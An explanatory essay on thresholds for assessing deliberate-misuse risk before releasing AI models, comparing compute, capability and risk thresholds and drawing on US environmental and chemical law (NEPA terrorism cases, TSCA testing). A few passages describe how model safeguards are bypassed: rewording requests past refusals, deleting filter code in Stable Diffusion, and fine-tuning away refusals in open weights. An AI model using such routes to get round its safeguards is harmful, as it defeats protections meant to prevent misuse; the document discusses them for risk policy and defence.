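# Thresholds for assessing deliberate-misuse risk before releasing AI models

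## What release thresholds are and what they trigger

A release threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must act before letting other people use it. The developer may have to study the danger, add protections or withhold the model. The models at issue are general-purpose, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis may also help a poisoner, and the developer must decide the terms of release before knowing who will use it.

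Other industries have long used such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation guidance that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. AI companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which described abilities that would call for new protections once a model had them. One reason to set a limit beforehand is that a company that has already paid for a model has a strong motive to find its risk acceptable once the results are in. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit chosen earlier makes this harder.

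### From intent to harm

Deliberate misuse is using a model with the intent to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) use nearly the same definition in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, which leaves out accidents and incompetent use. They concede that "harmful" is a contested and political word, and keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful.

Misuse hurts people only if someone intends it and acts on that intent, the model gives help that matters, the attempt succeeds, and the success does damage. Anderljung and Hazell call this process the Misuse Chain and divide it into broader stages: an actor acquires the means and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm by some route, and other people respond. In one of their examples, an AI system might design a new toxin, but somebody still has to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and distribute it, so controls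 on chemical precursors can stop an attack that software filters missed.

According to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a model often helps with only some of the tasks needed to cause harm, and attackers may already have tools that serve them better. The risk therefore depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences as well as on the model, and a laboratory test examines only the model.

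Misuse also differs from accident in being intentional, which makes a failure rate measured in ordinary traffic a poor guide to the failure rate under attack. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, and that rate doesn't depend on which parts of the plant the inspectors skipped. Attackers, however, look for whatever the inspectors skipped, choose targets where success would do the most damage or meet the least resistance, and try another approach when one fails. NIST observes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it. If a model's refusals fail for one wording in a thousand, ordinary users will hardly ever come across that wording, but a person who submits several thousand variants will probably find it and can then reuse it or pass it on.

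### Likelihood, severity and expected harm

Likelihood is the probability that a harmful event happens within a stated period, or the average number of such events if more than one could happen. Severity is the amount of harm that one event does, measured in deaths, injuries, money or some other unit. Multiplying the two gives expected harm, which is the average harm per period over a long run. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries commonly judge whether a risk is acceptable in these terms.

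For misuse, the likelihood itself has parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates from four factors, which follow the chain closely:

expected harm per year = people with intent × attempts per person per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The figures in this example are invented. One thousand people want to carry out an attack that would cause mass casualties. Each year 1% of them try, and 0.1% of those 10 attempts succeed, which is 0.01 successes a year on average, or one per century. If each success kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. If a developer then releases a model that doubles the success rate to 0.2%, expected successes rise to 0.02 a year and expected deaths to 200.

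The harm in any one year may be far from the average. Before the release, about one year in 100 brings 10,000 deaths and the rest bring none. A hazard that killed exactly 100 people every year would have the same expected harm, but a government might reasonably treat the two differently. Regulators who limit fatalities therefore tend to set several limits, each pairing a likelihood with a severity, including a separate one for accidents that kill many people at once.

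Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools the person would otherwise have. In the example, it is the increase from 0.1% to 0.2%. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists without it, here 100 expected deaths a year. Uplift alone doesn't determine marginal risk, because a model may also change the other factors. If the model in the example also doubled the share of people who try, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 400 a year, and a study of success rates alone would find only 100 of the 300 additional deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the four-factor method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that AI raised the total risk in seven of them. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contributed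 to the increase, and no single factor dominated. The paper describes its figures as tentative.

Measures of marginal risk can mislead in two ways. First, percentages can hide how much harm is added. Koessler and colleagues insist on absolute figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Second, the result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with each release, every increase can look small while the total risk climbs. Five releases that each raise the risk 10% above its previous level would raise it by 61% altogether, and a rule that considered only the latest increase might never stop any of them.

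### Three decisions, and why one number need not serve them all

The word "threshold" covers at least three decisions. An assessment trigger is the level of suspected risk at which a developer must study a possible misuse. A safeguard trigger is the level of assessed risk at which the developer must add protections, such as filters on requests or checks on customers. A release limit is the level of remaining risk above which the developer may not release the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, refers to the first two when it describes thresholds as the point where a model warrants closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

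Each decision depends on a different measure of risk. Suspected risk is a judgment made before the study and may be little more than a guess. Assessed risk is the study's estimate of the risk without protections, and corresponds to what risk managers call inherent risk. Residual risk is what remains once the protections are working, and the release limit applies to this risk.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. An unnecessary study wastes money and some weeks of expert time, whereas an unnecessary ban deprives everyone of the model's benefits and a missed danger may lead to deaths. It therefore makes sense to order a study on weak evidence but to require much stronger evidence before blocking a release.

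The invented model can show how the levels fit together. Suppose that a rule requires a study whenever a model might add 1 expected death a year, protections when the study puts the addition above 10, and no release while more than 50 remain. The model adds 100, so it needs protections. If these prevent four-fifths of the added harm, 20 expected deaths a year remain and the release may go ahead. With 10 as the only number for all three purposes, the developer would have to withhold the protected model. It would also have no duty to study a model under vague suspicion of adding 5, even though a study might have put the true figure at 60. (Whether 50 additional deaths a year could ever be tolerable is a separate question, and a much harder one.)

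Koessler and colleagues describe an arrangement, common in many industries, that uses two risk thresholds. Risk above the higher threshold is unacceptable, and the operator must reduce risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI models, with a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

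### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A developer or regulator has to choose what to measure as well as what a threshold should trigger. Three kinds of measure are in use or under discussion.

A compute threshold is a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so compute is somewhat related to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its practical strengths: accepted methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before the model exists, and operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. But the limit goes out of date as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use the model. A compute threshold can miss a small model with dangerous abilities and flag many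 large, harmless ones. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an assessment trigger, to select models for closer scrutiny, and legislators have written compute figures into law largely for that purpose.

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do or help a person do, and it serves as a stand-in for risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for such an ability, which is the main reason their own policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, usually as safeguard triggers. But an ability establishes only that harm is possible. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often leaving out the threat landscape, meaning who the likely attackers are and what they want. In the invented example, a good experiment could show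 that the model doubles the success rate without showing whether 1,000 people have the intent or only 10. With 10, the doubling adds 1 expected death a year instead of 100.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, it might forbid a release that raised the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, and it allows the same standard for biological and digital attacks. Its meaning depends on which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later adopted a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about as strict because the separate limits added up to 90 in a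 million. A limit on harm within twelve months of release would not cover harm from a weapon that takes three years to build.

The serious objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release its model can exploit the uncertainty to produce a low figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, work out roughly which capabilities would create that much risk, and make most of their decisions by testing for those capabilities. The risk threshold then informs the decision but doesn't settle it. This seems a sensible compromise, although any errors in the risk estimate will carry over into the capability threshold.

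### Access through servers and open weights

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how people access it. A company that keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers send it requests can filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot see what people do with it or recall it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that there is no way to roll back every copy or ensure that every copy receives a safety update. Protections are also easier to remove. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Refusals that come from training are built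 into the parameters, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed them. One skilled group can remove the protections and publish the altered model for others to use.

Protections that depend on a server may do little to keep a model within its threshold after an open release. The invented model met its release limit because safeguards cut the added harm from 100 expected deaths a year to 20. If users can remove those safeguards, the risk moves back towards 100, well above the limit of 50. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should test open weights for the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract by further training, and should treat a lower level of capability as dangerous than they would for a model behind a server.

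Customers of a hosted model can sometimes override its refusals too, if the company lets them fine-tune it. Open weights also help defenders and independent researchers, who can inspect a model and run it on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report* records broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with closed models and other existing technology. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish how much risk open models add.

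A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

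## When US environmental law requires an attack to be studied

A requirement to assess deliberate harm must specify how strong a suspicion has to be before someone must study it. American courts have argued about such a rule for two decades, mostly in disputes over attacks on nuclear sites. The cases concern the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of what they build or license.

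NEPA requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement describes in detail the action's effects, its unavoidable harms and the alternatives. An agency that is unsure whether the effects are significant may first write a shorter environmental assessment, which leads either to a "finding of no significant impact" or to a full statement. Under rules in force until 2025, agencies had to consider later and more distant effects if they were reasonably foreseeable.

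Under NEPA, an agency may find that a project is dangerous, publish the finding and approve the project anyway. In the terms used here for AI models, the Act has an assessment trigger but no safeguard trigger or release limit. Courts have disagreed about whether to set the threshold for assessment low when the harm would come from a criminal, even though crossing it only requires the agency to write a report.

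### Diablo Canyon and the "remote and highly speculative" test

In December 2001, three months after the attacks of September 11, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric applied for a licence to store up to 140 casks of spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon power plant in California. Without more storage, the plant's two reactors could not run beyond 2006. A local group called Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a resident asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, to study the effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site. The NRC refused, then wrote an environmental assessment that found the project would have no significant impact.

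The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed the NRC's refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the leading decision in favour of studying attacks. The court rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for refusing, which the agency had worked out in an earlier case about a different fuel store.

The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from the natural consequences of granting a licence. The court described a causal chain in which a federal action changes the physical environment and that change has an effect. The Supreme Court precedent the NRC relied on concerned the link between the change and its effect, but the Diablo Canyon dispute was about the earlier link, whether the licence might lead to an attack at all. For that link the court used a test from its own past cases, under which an agency may ignore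 consequences that are "remote and highly speculative". In 1988 it had applied the test to opponents' claims that an Air Force emergency network would make nuclear war more likely and would be a primary target in one, and found both claims too speculative to require study.

The court ruled differently on the fuel store, partly because the NRC never addressed Mothers for Peace's factual claims that the store would make an attack on the plant more likely and would itself be a primary target. The court also found the NRC's position hard to reconcile with its conduct. The commission was conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against terrorists, and since 1977 it had required plants to prepare for a design-basis threat, a defined attacker that a site must be able to defeat.

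The NRC also objected that nobody could determine the probability of an attack on a particular site, so any analysis would be meaningless. The same objection comes up over risk thresholds for AI models. The court answered that an analyst can identify likely methods of attack, the weapons, a site's weak points and the release of radioactivity in each scenario without quantifying the chance that anyone will attack. The NRC's own proposed policy of 1983 had recommended expert judgment, numerical or purely qualitative, for causes of accidents with scarce data, including sabotage. The court held that if a risk is not insignificant, the agency must take a "hard look" at it and may not avoid doing so by calling the risk unquantifiable.

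In the formula for expected harm, a study of this kind covers the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, but not the number of attackers or attempts. It can still be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack on casks standing in the open would release 100 units of radioactivity, and that earth banks around them would cut the release to 50. The banks halve the expected release whether attacks come once a century or once in a million years, as long as the banks don't change how often people attack. (California's energy commission had asked the NRC about earth banks and the spacing of the casks.) But the study can't establish whether the banks are worth their cost, because that depends on how often attacks come. An agency can comply without that frequency if the statute only requires it to be informed, but it would need the frequency to apply a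 release limit stated as a probability.

The NRC also argued that the petitioners, Mothers for Peace, wanted a "worst-case" analysis, which federal rules had not required since 1986. The court agreed about the rules but thought the point irrelevant, because the group had asked for the range of effects likely to follow an attack. In the court's view, the NRC had confused an improbable event with an extreme outcome. An improbable attack may do little damage. The court also cited a witness in another case who had described the loss of bald eagle nesting sites as both a worst case and quite likely.

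Finally, the NRC argued that NEPA's public procedures were the wrong place for sensitive security information. The court read a 1981 Supreme Court case, about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, to mean that an agency may withhold a sensitive analysis but must still carry it out and use it in the decision. The need for secrecy also did not justify refusing information that the public wanted to contribute.

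The court held only that the NRC could not categorically refuse to consider attacks. It sent the matter back without saying how thorough the study had to be or what the NRC had to conclude.

### Oyster Creek and the chain of causes

Three years later another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant before renewing its licence for 20 years. The court held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" with the agency's action, and that the effects of a terrorist attack do not.

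The phrase comes from *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court case the NRC had relied on at Diablo Canyon. After a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, residents argued that reopening the plant would damage their psychological health because they would fear another accident. The Court held that the causal chain from the reopening to this damage was too long. It compared the necessary link to proximate cause, the tort law doctrine that limits people's liability to harms closely enough connected to their actions.

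In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the idea to Mexican trucks. The president had decided to let them operate in the United States, and a safety agency was writing the rules for certifying them. The Court held that the agency did not have to study the environmental effects of the extra traffic, because it had no power to exclude a truck that met its rules. The Court accepted that the agency's action might be a "but for" cause, meaning that the traffic would not have come without it, but this was not enough to make the agency responsible for the effects.

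The Third Circuit inferred from these two cases that an agency's duty ends roughly where its control ends. The NRC controls the equipment inside a plant, but other agencies control the airspace above it. The court also considered the causal chain too long, because an aircraft attack would require at least two intervening events: a crime by a third party and a failure by all the government agencies responsible for preventing terrorist attacks.

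The court found support in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under it, another person's crime normally cuts off the responsibility of whoever created the opportunity for it, unless the first person realised, or should have realised, that someone might take the opportunity. The commentary mentions temptations to which a "recognizable percentage of humanity" would yield, and places where unusually vicious people are likely to be. New Jersey had shown neither. The court also considered six factors for deciding whether an intervening act relieves the first person of responsibility, and found that five favoured the NRC. An airborne attack on a nuclear plant would be extraordinary, a third person would carry it out independently of the NRC, and that person's act would be wrongful and far more culpable than anything the NRC had done. The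 sixth factor counted against the NRC because an attack would cause much the same damage as a severe accident.

Two federal appeals courts have refused to hold fertilizer makers responsible for terrorist bombings. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued the makers of the fertilizer that terrorists had used to bomb it in 1993. The Third Circuit held that the bombing was not a natural or probable consequence of any defect in the product, and that the terrorists' acts broke the chain of causation. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the Tenth Circuit likewise refused to hold a manufacturer responsible for the Oklahoma City bombing. Like a general-purpose AI model, fertilizer has many legitimate buyers and a few dangerous ones, so these rulings are probably the closest tort precedents for misuse of a model among the cases discussed here.

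The court also ruled against New Jersey on an independent ground. In a 1996 study of all nuclear plants, the NRC had judged the risk of sabotage to be small and the likely damage no worse than that from a severe accident with an internal cause. New Jersey offered no evidence that an aircraft attack would have different effects, or that the NRC could analyse it more meaningfully. The state might therefore have lost even under the Diablo Canyon test.

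### The arguments for each test

*Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, sets out the federal government's objections to the 2006 ruling. The government argued that buying a valuable watch does not cause its theft, and that terrorism threatens the whole country whatever the NRC decides about a particular site. It also argued that repeating under NEPA the security work the NRC already does under other laws would take up staff time and produce little new information, and that each additional document would add to the risk of disclosure.

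This argument is persuasive largely because the alternative is so broad. After 2001 anyone could foresee an attack on a large bridge, a stadium or a railway. If foresight alone created a duty to study, agencies would have to discuss terrorism in almost every project, and copying a standard paragraph from one report into the next would make nobody safer. A rule based on what the agency controls would at least direct its effort to matters it can change.

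The Department of Justice also had a good reply to the claim that the NRC's security work contradicted its legal position. An agency can prepare for a very unlikely event without making it more likely. The western appeals court had itself held in 2004 that the Navy did not trigger NEPA by allowing for a missile accident when it planned the layout of a base. The Navy had put the risk of an accidental explosion at between one in 100 million and one in 100 trillion. If taking precautions proved that a danger was significant, agencies would take on extra legal duties by being careful.

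The main argument on the other side is that proximate cause was designed for tort law. A manufacturer that loses a case like *Arcadian* may have to pay for the damage from an entire bombing, whereas an agency that loses a NEPA case has to write a report. A chain of causes too long to justify making a manufacturer pay may still justify requiring a report. The Third Circuit noted that NEPA, unlike the tort rules it was borrowing, does not depend on negligence. It also pointed out that agencies have limited time and money, but it didn't consider whether the lighter burden should allow a longer chain.

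A test that counts intervening events would also exclude attacks regardless of how likely or damaging they are, because every successful terrorist attack involves a criminal and a failure by those who should have stopped him. Several of the *Restatement* factors have the same defect, because they reduce the NRC's responsibility as the attacker's guilt grows. That is reasonable when a court is dividing up blame, but it is an odd way to choose which dangers to investigate. Although the NRC could not control an attacker, it did control the design of the target, including the strength of the casks and the distance between them.

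The case for the Diablo Canyon test seems stronger when the duty is only to study an attack, but the test is vague. "Remote" suggests a low probability and "highly speculative" suggests a lack of evidence, but the court never said how low the probability or how weak the evidence must be to excuse an agency from studying it.

Most precedents favour the NRC, but some support it less strongly than they appear to. Lighty, a lawyer at the commission, reports in *Circuit-Splitting the Atom* (2014) that four of the five appeals courts to consider the question put criminal or terrorist acts outside NEPA. But the Department of Justice had conceded that several of the earlier decisions rested partly on other grounds. In one, about new rail lines, the agency had already done a safety analysis. In another, about plastic liquor bottles that a "deranged criminal" might tamper with, the challengers had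 shown no environmental effect and had raised the issue too late. The department told the Supreme Court that the circuits did not yet squarely conflict, and recommended against hearing the Diablo Canyon case although it thought the ruling was wrong. The Supreme Court declined the case in 2007. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), the Oyster Creek decision then created a circuit split. New Jersey did not ask the Supreme Court to resolve it.

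### How little study can satisfy the duty

After losing in 2006, the NRC wrote a supplement to its assessment of the Diablo Canyon store. Its staff used information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies to select attacks they considered plausible, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. They took release estimates from general studies of fuel stores and checked whether those studies' assumptions suited Diablo Canyon. The staff calculated that the nearest resident would receive a radiation dose of less than 5 rem, and probably much less. They also wrote that they could not readily quantify the probability of an attack but judged it qualitatively "acceptable". The NRC again found no significant impact, so it did not write a full environmental impact statement.

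Mothers for Peace objected that the NRC had left out an attack in which the fuel and its zirconium cladding catch fire and contaminate a wide area. The details were secret, so the group could not test the NRC's choice of scenarios, and it asked for a closed hearing. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the same three Ninth Circuit judges who had ruled for the group in 2006 ruled against it. They held that NEPA does not require hearings and that the NRC could reasonably decide that even a closed one was too risky, although the group's lawyer and expert may have had security clearances. The judges also accepted that NRC staff knew of the fire scenario and had assured the commission that it did not change the finding. The litigation had lasted nearly a decade and produced a short supplement whose central assumptions outsiders could not check.

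The Ninth Circuit applied an even lighter duty in *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. United States Department of Defense* (2016). The Navy planned to redevelop a 15-acre waterfront site in San Diego, with hotels and shops beside its offices. Its environmental assessment reported no known specific threat to the site and dismissed terrorism as too speculative to analyse. The court held that the duty to consider attacks extended to this non-nuclear site, which housed military commands in the middle of a city. It also held that the Navy was wrong to rely on the absence of a known threat, because threats change constantly and the need to consider an attack does not depend on whether the intelligence services have heard of a plot at the time of the study.

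The Navy still won. Its assessment referred to the Defense Department's building standards, which were written with vehicle bombs, mail bombs, attacks from boats, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons in mind. The majority held that this reference and the Navy's replies to public comments amounted to a sufficient "hard look". Judge Carr dissented, writing that the Navy had strengthened the site's defences but had never assessed what an attack would do to the environment, and that it should have examined at least a few scenarios. His reading is closer to the 2006 decision, which required attention to the effects of an attack. An agency that cites its safeguards instead of assessing those effects does not show how much harm an attack could do if the safeguards failed.

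Even this modest duty applied unevenly across the country, because an appeals court's ruling binds only within its own region. In October 2006 the western court applied its Diablo Canyon decision to the Department of Energy's plan for a high-containment biological laboratory at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Less than seven weeks later the department adopted a policy for all its sites, *Need to Consider Intentional Destructive Acts in NEPA Documents* (2006). Every environmental assessment and impact statement was to explicitly address the possible consequences of sabotage and terrorism, whether or not the project was nuclear.

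Unlike the Energy Department, which adopted a national policy, the NRC considered attacks only in the western states where it had to. One commissioner dissented, calling the NRC's policy unnecessary and risky. Lighty points out that 8 of the NRC's 114 major licensed facilities (7%) were in the region, compared with 20 of the Energy Department's 73 major sites (27%). The Energy Department had also been studying sabotage voluntarily for years, so a national policy changed less for it. The department's experience is evidence against the prediction that such reviews would be unmanageable, although an agency may manage them easily by keeping them superficial.

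### Low-probability catastrophes and the changes of 2025 and 2026

For almost four decades, a government-wide rule dealt with catastrophes that were unlikely and poorly understood. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, had at first required agencies that lacked important information to analyze the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In the council's example, a power plant's cooling system might draw in an unknown number of young fish, so the agency would have to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery.

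In 1986 the council replaced this requirement with a new version of the rule, 40 CFR 1502.22. An agency that lacked information now had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. These included catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence, avoided pure conjecture and stayed within reason. The council set no minimum probability, so an agency had to study an unlikely disaster if its mechanism was well understood, but could ignore one that somebody had merely imagined.

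The council rescinded all its NEPA regulations effective April 11, 2025, according to *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026), by Kriha, Hill and Craddock of the law firm Holland & Knight. A presidential order and a federal appeals ruling prompted the change, and a district court had also decided that the council never had the authority to make binding rules. Each agency now writes its own procedures, with guidance from the council. The 2006 decision probably remains valid because, although the court used the regulation to answer the NRC's point about worst cases, it derived the duty to consider attacks from the statute. As an independent agency, the NRC had in any case followed the council's regulations only voluntarily.

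The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* may matter more. As Kriha and colleagues summarise it, the court held that NEPA does not require an agency to evaluate the effects of projects over which it has no regulatory authority. This supports the reasoning in the Oyster Creek case, which was decided on the limits of the NRC's control. It is still unclear how the decision applies to terrorism, because a terrorist attack is not a project awaiting another agency's approval, and the NRC does have authority over the store or reactor that an attacker would damage.

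On July 7, 2026, the NRC proposed a new NEPA rule of its own. It would limit environmental reviews to effects that the commission has legal authority to address, generally those on radiological health and safety and on the common defence and security. It would exclude effects at the end of a lengthy causal chain and effects that the commission cannot prevent. Kriha and colleagues do not discuss terrorism, and the text as they describe it could support arguments for or against reviewing attacks. A release of radioactivity after an attack is a radiological effect and a security matter, which would bring it within the review. But the NRC has long maintained that the causal chain leading to an attack is too long, and the new wording would give it a regulation to cite.

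The proposal would also create new categorical exclusions, including one for licence renewals, for classes of action that need no environmental assessment. A renewal like Oyster Creek's might then go ahead without any document in which the NRC could discuss an attack. When the NRC did write an assessment, it would be limited to one year and 75 pages. The commission invited comments on the proposal until August 21, 2026. The new definition has no legal force unless the NRC adopts a final rule, which would take effect 30 days after publication. Kriha and colleagues expect lawsuits if the NRC adopts the rule in its present form.

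### The two tests applied to a model release

NEPA binds federal agencies and covers environmental effects, so it does not require a private company to study its model before release. To see how the courts' tests would apply to such a release, suppose Congress gave AI companies a duty to study worded like NEPA's but also covering deaths and injuries. A company plans to publish the weights of a new model. Its testers have found that the model helps untrained people through several difficult steps in making a poison. The police know of no plot to use the model this way, and nobody knows how many people would try.

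The Diablo Canyon test would almost certainly require the company to study the misuse. The testers' results are evidence of a specific danger, so the company could not dismiss the whole category as remote and highly speculative. It could not refuse because the risk had no numerical probability or, after the San Diego ruling, because there was no known plot. If the company already filtered questions about poisons in its hosted products, a court might treat the filters as a sign that the company took the danger seriously, as the Ninth Circuit treated the NRC's security review. The study could be brief and largely secret. A different model might not need to be studied at all if no test results or other facts suggested that it helped poisoners.

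A court that followed the Oyster Creek decision would probably excuse the company, because a poisoning would require a crime by a user and, in most cases, a failure by the police or by the suppliers who check orders for dangerous chemicals. Fertilizer makers were not liable even though they, too, could foresee that somebody might misuse their product.

But the company would have a weaker defence than the NRC had. The NRC could not close the airspace over New Jersey, but the company can decline to publish the weights or keep the model on its own servers. The Third Circuit also suggested that building a new facility might be more closely linked to an attack than relicensing an old one, and a new model is more like new construction. The victims' lawyers could also invoke the *Restatement* exception, because a company that offers a model to everyone should realise that its users will include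 some of the unusually vicious people the commentary describes.

The outcome would depend largely on when the court measured control. If the court looked only at the period after release, a company that gave up control by publishing the weights would have a lighter duty to study the release than one that kept control. A duty to study a release beforehand should therefore depend on the control the company has when it decides whether to release.

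## How chemical and pollution law weighs probability against severity

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) regulates private companies, whereas NEPA makes federal agencies study their own decisions. TSCA lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a manufacturer to test a chemical, restrict it or stop making it. For a chemical already on the market, EPA needs less evidence to order a test than to impose a restriction, so the Act's assessment trigger is lower than its safeguard trigger.

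### Testing on suspicion

The testing provision in the U.S. Code applies when making, using or disposing of a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment" and too little information exists to determine its effects. EPA must also find that testing is necessary to fill the gap. To restrict a chemical, EPA originally had to find that it "presents or will present" such a risk. Since 2016, the wording has been "presents".

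The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided how much suspicion "may" requires in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). The case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use up entirely in making other products, so consumers never touch it. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year. Animal studies suggested that EHA damaged the liver and the fetus, and that chemicals of similar structure caused cancer. EPA thought workers might get EHA on their skin and ordered three sets of animal tests.

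The manufacturers argued that before requiring testing, EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. Chief Judge Wald, writing for the court, rejected this. She reasoned that if testing required a probability above one half, restricting a chemical would have to require an even higher one, and nothing in the Act set so high a standard. A congressional report had also pointed out that if EPA could establish the risk, it should already be regulating the chemical. But the same report ruled out requiring tests on "mere conjecture or speculation". The court therefore left EPA to judge what was enough between those two extremes, and upheld its reading that it needs a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people are exposed to the chemical and that it is toxic enough at that exposure to create an unreasonable risk.

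Much of the dispute was about whether gloves protected workers from EHA. The manufacturers submitted a survey of how many workers wore gloves and a study of how well the gloves kept chemicals out. EPA criticised the methods of both. The court held that EPA could infer exposure from the way factories made and used EHA, without documenting any actual instance, unless the industry's evidence reduced exposure to a theoretical possibility. Exposure did not have to be frequent. EPA expected only occasional spills, but one dose of a chemical that harms fetuses may be enough.

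Although the bar for risk was low, EPA still had to support its findings with facts. Courts review test rules under TSCA for "substantial evidence", a stricter review than most agency decisions receive. In *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the Third Circuit upheld a testing rule although the evidence was too weak to justify regulation, and described EPA's burden as proving "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". An agency can see more clearly what it must put on the record under this standard than under NEPA's "remote and highly speculative" test.

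The 1988 ruling rests partly on a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. Wald found the Act ambiguous and deferred to EPA's reasonable interpretation, but since 2024 judges have had to find the best reading themselves. They would probably reach the same answer because of the contrast between "may present" and "presents".

A chemical can stay on the market while it is tested under this provision. A federal committee recommended EHA for testing in May 1984, EPA issued its rule in November 1986, and the last results arrived in June 1988. Factories could keep using EHA throughout. In 2016 Congress allowed EPA to demand tests by order instead of going through the slow process of writing a rule. But National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) predicts that EPA is unlikely to issue more orders until it has reviewed health and safety studies that companies must submit in 2027.

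### New chemicals before they are sold

A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify EPA at least 90 days in advance. Before 2016, the company could start production if EPA did nothing in that time. Now EPA must make a finding first. Production may start if EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If EPA finds that it does present such a risk, EPA must restrict or prohibit it. EPA must also impose restrictions if the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk or if there is too little information to judge.

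The words "may present" thus allow stricter regulation of a new chemical than of an existing one. They allowed EPA to require tests of EHA while production continued, but they allow it to limit production of a new chemical, and a lack of data counts against the company. A practical reason for the difference is that nobody yet depends on a chemical that isn't on sale, so a delay does less harm and EPA doesn't have to recover anything from customers. A model whose weights are still private is in much the same position.

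A rule requiring approval before sale depends on the reviewer having enough staff. By mid-2026 EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of new-chemical notices, according to the National Law Review, but the agency's authority to charge fees was about to expire and congressional committees were considering cutting its budget.

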